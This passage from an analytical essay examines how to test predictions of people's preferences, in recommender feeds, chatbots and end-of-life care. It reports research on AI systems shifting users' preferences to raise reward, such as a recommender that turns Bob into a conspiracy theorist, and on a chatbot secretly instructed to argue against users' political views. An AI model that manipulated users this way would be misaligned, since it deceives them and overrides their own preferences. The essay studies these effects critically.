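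The episode is weaker evidence about what users wanted than it may appear. The people in the A/B test liked the new version, and OpenAI judged it partly by the Model Spec, its own description of how its models should behave, which discourages flattery. OpenAI did not publish figures on how many users disliked the update or how many of those who had liked it changed their minds. It could have asked some of the test's participants a month later whether they had acted on the chatbot's advice and, if so, whether they were glad they had.

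### Predictions that make themselves true

A recommender system can also raise its accuracy by changing what people do. Suppose a streaming service predicts the genre of the next film each viewer plays, and is right 40 per cent of the time. It labels Priya and many other viewers as liking thrillers, and fills most of their home pages with them. A year later, these viewers mostly play thrillers, and the service's predictions for them are right 80 per cent of the time.

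Perhaps Priya always liked thrillers and the service's recommendations took a while to match her taste. Or perhaps she had no particular taste for them, and plays them now because the service shows her little else. The figure would be 80 per cent in both cases. Testing on held-out data doesn't show which explanation is right, because she made the held-out choices from the same page of thrillers.

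The service can find out with an experiment. When it first identifies the likely thriller fans, it chooses half of them at random and keeps showing them a page that mixes all genres. It still predicts what these viewers will play but doesn't act on the predictions. The two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference comes from the pages they saw.

If the service also reaches 80 per cent for the viewers with mixed pages, it has learned their tastes. If it stays at 40 per cent for them, the whole improvement came from filling the page with thrillers. If it reaches 60 per cent, it gained 20 points by learning and 20 by changing what people saw.

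Those last 20 points may mean that viewers have come to like thrillers, or just that they play whatever is easiest to find, as Joe takes whichever food is at the front of the counter. To find out which, the service could show everyone the mixed page for a month. If thrillers then make up 60 per cent of plays in both groups, the thriller pages had no lasting effect on what people choose. If they make up 70 per cent among the viewers who had seen the thriller pages and 60 per cent among the rest, those pages have changed people's tastes, or at least their habits.

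This experiment measures an average effect, so it can't show whether Priya's own taste existed before. It also can't show whether a new taste is unwelcome, since she may be delighted to have discovered thrillers.

Outsiders can run similar experiments. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) describes a browser extension that altered people's feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit, with two sevenths of participants randomly assigned to a control group. It is hard to keep people in such a study. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. If people leave one group at a higher rate than another, the groups may no longer be comparable.

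### Which preferences should count

If a system can change what people want, a developer also has to decide whether to serve the old preferences or the new ones. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If a recommender system shows him some anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more.

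The first time the system does this, Bob's reaction is worth −100. Each later time is worth 100 to the person he has become. Over three rounds the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions at the time will convert him. Carroll and colleagues show that converting him gives the highest total whenever there are more than two rounds. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to get as many clicks as possible have essentially this objective.

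The system could predict Bob's preferences perfectly at every step and still change them. A tester who compared its predictions with his reactions would never find an error. Bob would have objected at the start, but by the end of the run he no longer has the preferences he would have objected from.

A system that serves only the preferences someone had at the start has no incentive to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but if he already was one when it learned his preferences, it would act to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues also describe Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences while he endorses unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages those thoughts, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

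They compare eight possible objectives for a system whose users can change. Each one either rewards some influence that people would not want or is so cautious that in many situations the system would do nothing. They do not think this makes helping people impossible, since people help friends whose preferences change without a theory of which preferences count. But a developer who says that a model is right about what Bob wants has to specify whether that means Bob before or after his preferences change.

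Developers could also try to estimate such changes before releasing a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes a way to do this and to penalise a system for unwanted changes. According to the paper, developers can check the method's predictions of behaviour but not its estimates of preferences.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Bob's conversion is a made-up example, and real people may be harder to change. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot in everyday use could change people's opinions. They built a chatbot service and had 3,160 registered voters from three American states use it for four weeks to get used to it.

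For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with secret instructions to argue against their opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It did this only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, such as one about jobs. The other participants used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

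| | Eight weeks of covert remarks | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The change of 1 percentage point is too small to distinguish from no change. One reason is that the chatbot rarely had a good opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added an economic news story and suggested topics to create more openings.

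The shortage of opportunities to make the arguments does not fully explain the result. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received the chatbot's arguments was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings received more of the arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark is probably much less persuasive than a conversation devoted to the subject.

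Participants with the secretly instructed chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried to reshape opinions this way could lose some of its users.

This is reassuring about covert remarks on one policy, but less so about persuasion in general. People answered the questions right after the open conversation, so part of its large effect may have faded later. But in a separate test, Velez and colleagues had people discuss social media with a chatbot that secretly favoured it. Their attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The main experiment also used deliberately restrained instructions, and its participants knew they were in a study.

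A feed can influence its users at any time because it selects everything they see. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, in which turning on the "For You" feed appeared to make people's political opinions more conservative. The effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. Results on political opinions may not apply to a taste for thrillers, but they make it risky for a service to assume that its users would have had the same preferences without it.

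### The case for behavioural data

Companies still have good reasons to rely on behaviour. They observe it constantly, while few users answer surveys or adjust their settings, so a service that waited for users to say what they wanted would learn very little about most of them. In an experiment reported in *Compass* (2026), people who could correct their social media feeds by hand did so less than twice on average, even though their feeds matched their preferences less well than the feeds of people using a more automatic system.

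What people say they want in general may also differ from what they like when they get it. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports a poll in which 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. But among the heaviest users, 44 per cent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 per cent preferred chronological ones. These users have the most experience of the feeds, but the feeds may have shaped their tastes, or people who like algorithmic feeds may use social media more.

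*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested feeds built from people's own descriptions of what they wanted. When people filled in a structured form, 33 per cent preferred the resulting feed to a baseline, 28 per cent preferred the baseline, and the rest had no preference, so the form gave them no clear benefit. When people were interviewed instead, 48 per cent preferred the new feed and 29 per cent the baseline. The form result supports the companies' doubts about stated wishes, but the interview result suggests that part of the problem is how companies ask people what they want.

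Giving people what they ask for can have side effects too. Milli and colleagues built each person a feed from the ten tweets they most wanted to see, out of roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers caution that they had few tweets to choose from and that the result may not generalise. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), news feeds that young adults arranged for themselves exposed them to opposing views about as much as a feed designed to maximise engagement did.

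The companies' strongest evidence is that people often enjoy what their behaviour predicts. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually want to read with ones based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind, and enjoyed it more. But they felt their time had been less well spent, and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. A company that measures only clicks and enjoyment would pick the first kind, but might pick the second if it also tracked whether people come back.

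## Patients who can no longer be asked

A company that doubts its model of a user can ask the user, but doctors cannot ask a patient in a coma. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) cites studies in which a quarter to a third of adults in hospital could not make their own decisions when an important treatment choice came up.

In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) describe S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped at home. Doctors revived her, but her brain had gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. She left no advance directive (written instructions for such a situation), and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue. Doctors usually ask relatives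 to decide as the patient would have decided. This standard, called substituted judgment, requires them to predict the choice of someone who cannot tell them if they are wrong.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers test relatives by asking a healthy or at least competent person what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and separately asking a relative to guess the answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the person in a coma and on a breathing machine, and after a few months the doctor thinks recovery is unlikely. Both must say whether the person would want anyone to try to revive them if their heart stopped.

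*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) combines the results of 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of people and 19,526 paired answers. Relatives and other representatives guessed the patient's answer correctly about 68 per cent of the time. Representatives the patient had picked did no better than those the law would have appointed, and talking about treatment beforehand did not help. In several studies, doctors did worse than relatives.

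Random guesses between yes and no would be right half the time, so relatives evidently know something, but it may be only what most people want. Shalowitz and colleagues compared relatives with a rule that uses no information about the individual. The rule predicts that patients will want life-saving treatment if it gives them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and will otherwise refuse it. It came from surveys, including one in which 75 per cent of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The scenarios that allowed a comparison were probably easier than average. On these, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and relatives 78.4 per cent.

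The comparison may slightly overstate the rule's accuracy. Many scenarios described recovery as "unlikely" without giving a number, and the researchers treated any such negative description as a prediction of refusal, although an unlikely recovery can easily have a chance above 1 per cent. Even so, relatives were not visibly more accurate than a rule that treats everyone alike, despite having known the patients for years.

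Relatives and the rule might still be right about different patients. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree in about 66 per cent of cases, and 93 per cent of those shared predictions would be correct. But a daughter who assumes that her father wants what most people want will make the same mistakes as the rule, so her agreement with it is not further evidence that the prediction is correct.

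Relatives may also recommend what they would want themselves. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which relatives' own values and their assumptions about life with dementia seemed to affect their recommendations. Some people would overrule a known preference. In a survey experiment summarised in NBER's *Decision-Making by Medical Surrogates for End-of-Life Patients* (2024), 23 per cent of respondents thought that a representative should choose life-extending care for a physically impaired patient who preferred comfort care. Because a relative's decision is not always a prediction of what the patient would want, a tester has to ask for that prediction separately.

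### Predicting from similar people or from the patient's own words

Annette Rid and David Wendler built on the idea behind the simple rule when they proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about imagined treatments and record facts such as their age, religion and education. A program would then find which facts correlate with which answers. If 90 per cent of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's disease, the program would predict that a 70-year-old patient who fits that description would refuse them. Rid and Wendler considered using the prediction as an aid to discussion, as a default that relatives could reject, or as a stronger default that only compelling evidence about the patient could override.

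Starke, Schopp and colleagues built the first machine-learning version, which they describe in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of health and ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that medical records would probably contain, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent.

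Comparing the models with partners is more informative than comparing them with the 68 per cent from earlier studies, because those studies asked different questions. The models' margin over a baseline that always predicts the more common answer also indicates how much they had learned about individuals.

Earp and colleagues propose a personalised predictor, a digital twin made by fine-tuning a language model on one patient's emails, social media posts, medical records and questionnaire answers. A predictor based on groups will usually be wrong about people who differ from their group, but S's own writing might show that she would want the feeding to continue even if most women her age would not. The twin would also predict how she would want others to make the decision and how sure she would be.

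Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that by April 2026 they had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They suggest that a twin based on a long medical interview would do much better than most relatives if it were about 85 per cent accurate, a figure they take from Park's interview twins. But the raw accuracy of Park's twins was about 69 per cent, on a general survey of attitudes. The 85 per cent figure is that accuracy divided by how consistently people answered the same survey themselves.

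### Why nobody can check the real answer

The accuracy figures for relatives, the simple rule and the Swiss models all come from predicting competent people's answers to hypothetical questions. The aim is to predict what a patient would have wanted in the situation that has actually arisen, and Earp and colleagues give four reasons why a tester cannot confirm such a prediction. S may have left no record of what she thought about tube feeding. Nobody can ask her now, though any wishes she can still express may be a clue. If doctors stop the feeding and she dies, nobody can ask her afterwards. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before, because the illness may have changed her, perhaps so deeply that it is doubtful whether she is the same person.

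These obstacles make some mistakes harder to detect than others. Doctors may hear complaints from a patient who recovers after unwanted treatment, but not from one who dies after they wrongly withhold treatment. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients treated on a predictor's recommendation, 40 recover enough to be asked, and 36 of those are glad they were treated. The approval rate is 90 per cent, but it excludes the other 60 patients and everyone for whom the predictor recommended against treatment.

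There is also some doubt about what the predictor should predict. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient who needs drugs through a drip but has always refused drips because of a morbid fear of needles. They think the predictor should recommend the drip if it fits the patient's deeper values, even though the patient would have said no. This is close to the view that people's true preferences are the ones they would have on reflection. It also makes the usual test harder to interpret, because if the patient had refused a drip in a survey, a predictor that did what Earp and colleagues want would get that question wrong.

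They argue that the same uncertainty affects every way of making these decisions, including asking relatives, so researchers should compare the methods instead of demanding certainty from one. Researchers could do this by testing how well relatives, population-based predictors and personalised predictors each predict the same competent people's answers. They could also make predictions about people who are close to losing capacity, using only earlier data, and compare these with what the people say shortly before the loss and, if they recover, afterwards.

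For example, a man about to have heart surgery might say that he would not want to spend more than a month on a breathing machine. The operation leaves him confused for two weeks. If he gives the same answer after recovering, a predictor's claim that he would accept a year would be hard to defend. If he instead says that he would accept a year, the predictor might have been wrong about what he wanted before the operation and right about what he wanted afterwards, or he might have misjudged beforehand what the machine would be like.

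### Preferences that change with illness

Such changes may be common. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that asked 5,711 seriously ill patients about their wishes at least twice. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Earlier reviews had found preferences fairly stable, but they relied on studies that asked only twice and over short periods. In the new review's better studies, the share of patients who changed was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional time they were asked.

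Part of that rise could come from the researchers classing a patient as unstable after a single change, since more interviews give more chances for one. If a patient has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, the chance that her answers will differ is 18 per cent over two interviews and 52 per cent over seven. The reviewers also used the highest rate of change when a study reported several.

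Random error does not explain all the changes in patients' answers. In some of the studies, changes were associated with a recent hospital stay, hopelessness or a poor understanding of the illness. A patient may ask for aggressive treatment only because she wrongly thinks it will cure her, so a model that predicts her present answer could be wrong about the answer she would give if she were informed.

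Some wishes are more stable than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* reports a study in which frail older people rated the importance of six aims at the start and again after 12 and 24 weeks. At least 80 per cent were consistent about each of five aims, including comfort and independence. Only 61 per cent were consistent about extending life, the aim that matters most in decisions about resuscitation and breathing machines. According to *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, most studies of older people's wishes have involved white people living at home in North America or Europe, so researchers know less about other groups.

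A personalised predictor could use messages from the patient's last few weeks, whereas an advance directive may be many years old. But most people wrote their emails mainly when they were well. A predictor trained on those emails might accurately describe what the person wanted when healthy but miss what they came to want after months of illness.

### Different wording, different patient

In *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin doubts that language models can predict what a patient would want. Sharadin points out that politeness, punctuation and word choice can substantially change a model's answers. Wording that works for one model may not work for another, and training a model further on a patient's emails may change which wording works. Developers could also build many reasonable versions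 of the predictor. These might disagree about S, and a doctor would have no principled way to choose among them.

Earp and colleagues reply that developers can test different wordings and combine the answers, and that wording affects relatives too. A tester can measure a predictor's sensitivity to wording without knowing what the patient wanted. If the predictor recommends feeding S when a doctor asks politely and recommends stopping when the doctor asks bluntly, at least one recommendation is wrong. But passing this or any other consistency test would not show that the predictor is right about her.

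Sharadin also worries that a system rewarded for accurate predictions might make people's preferences easier to predict, as a recommender system can. It couldn't influence a patient already in a coma, but it could influence people earlier. Earp and colleagues welcome other ethicists' suggestion that the predictor draft an advance directive for a competent person to correct. This is better than consulting it only after the person has lost capacity, because the person can reject its mistakes. As with Daniel's meal-planning app, though, a tester should record the person's own answers before showing them the draft.

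### Unhelpful or unnecessary

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient's records contain relevant evidence. If a woman wrote to a close friend a month before her accident that she could imagine nothing worse than life on a machine with severe brain damage, her family can read the message without the predictor. If she never wrote anything relevant, the language model will rely on patterns learned from other people, and her family may mistake the result for her view, especially if it imitates her style.

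Mixed evidence can be worse. Marchegiani imagines a woman who spent most of her life in a church that teaches that withdrawing life support is a sin. Her messages repeat this teaching hundreds of times, but she recently told a friend in private that she has doubts. She still gives her family the old view because she fears their judgement. A model trained on all her messages will probably reproduce the view she expressed most often, because it won't retain when she said each thing or to whom.

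Marchegiani would replace the predictor with a search tool that finds relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their dates and sources, under headings for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them. The tool's output is easier to check than a prediction, but it exposes more of the private lives of the patient and the people who wrote to her. It may also leave the family as undecided as before.

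The argument is strongest when one message settles the question or when there is nothing to go on. Many patients probably leave evidence somewhere in between. A man may never mention breathing machines but still show in hundreds of small remarks how much he hates depending on others, how he weighs risks and what he thought of his brother's last year in hospital. A program might combine these clues better than a family reading a list of quotations. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of tool the records of competent volunteers and comparing how well each helps relatives predict the volunteers' answers.

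Researchers could also test whether a prediction depends on the patient's own records by training a second copy of the model on a stranger's records, much as Ahn and colleagues matched people with somebody else's twin. If predictions for many patients are just as accurate with strangers' records, the personal data add nothing to accuracy. This test doesn't require tracing a trained model's answer to a particular email, which, as Marchegiani rightly says, nobody can do reliably.

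### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Some critics would object even to a predictor that was always right. Sharadin compares predicting a patient's wishes from group data to sentencing an offender by how often people of the same race reoffend. A court should consider what affects this offender's behaviour, and doctors should consider what would have mattered to this patient. On this view, doctors who rely on a program that correctly predicts S's refusal from her age and education have still not treated the decision as hers.

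Earp and colleagues answer with the case of a relative who remembers what the patient recently said about treatment but doesn't know the reasons for it. Few people would call it disrespectful to act on that report. They add that patients often cannot explain their own preferences, so it would be unfair to demand a full explanation from a program. This is a good reply to the claim that a predictor must understand the patient's reasons. It is a weaker defense of a predictor based on groups, because the relative is passing on something the patient said, while the predictor relies on correlations with traits such as age.

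The reasons behind a prediction can also affect its accuracy. A predictor might expect a man to refuse aggressive treatment because most people in his group do. It may be right about him for years, then fail when his daughter is due to marry in a month and he would accept almost any treatment to be there. Testers could look for such failures by adding a fact that matters to a particular volunteer and checking whether the prediction changes when the volunteer's answer does.

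But accuracy tests cannot settle the moral objection. Funer and Hempeler argue that an advance directive is more than evidence of what someone would choose, because writing it is a decision. If a man has refused a breathing machine in a valid directive, a prediction that he would now accept one does not have the same authority, even if the predictor is usually right. Earp and colleagues agree that explicit instructions come first and that respecting people involves more than giving them what they prefer. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors might help when a patient has left no instructions, but they want developers to put as much effort into helping people write instructions as into building predictors.

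People can also have preferences about who decides, or about which records a program may use. Someone might want her husband to decide even if a program would guess her wishes more accurately. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor in advance. They also cite research in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often do not know what the patient wants.

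### When the test shares the predictor's mistakes

Tests on competent volunteers can rule out a bad method. If a method fails to predict volunteers' answers, or does no better than a rule that ignores who they are, there is no good reason to trust its prediction of what S wanted. Such tests can also show whether adding personal records improves predictions of the volunteers' answers.

Survey answers are less reliable for comparing a predictor with relatives, because a predictor trained on them may learn how they mislead. In a deliberately extreme example, 20 out of 100 people say in a survey that they would refuse a breathing machine, but they would accept one if the time came. The predictor has learned how people answer surveys, so it matches 75 of the 100 answers, including all 20 misleading ones. The relatives match only 68, because they know those 20 people well enough to predict that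 they would accept.

| | Matches survey answers | Matches what people would really want |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 75 | 55 |
| Relatives | 68 | 88 |

The predictor scores higher on the test but would serve the patients much worse. The opposite could also happen, since Shalowitz and colleagues think stress and grief may make relatives less accurate in real cases than in imagined ones. Following people who lose capacity and later recover could show which effect is larger for them. Applying the result to patients like S, who may never recover, would still require assuming that they resemble those who do.
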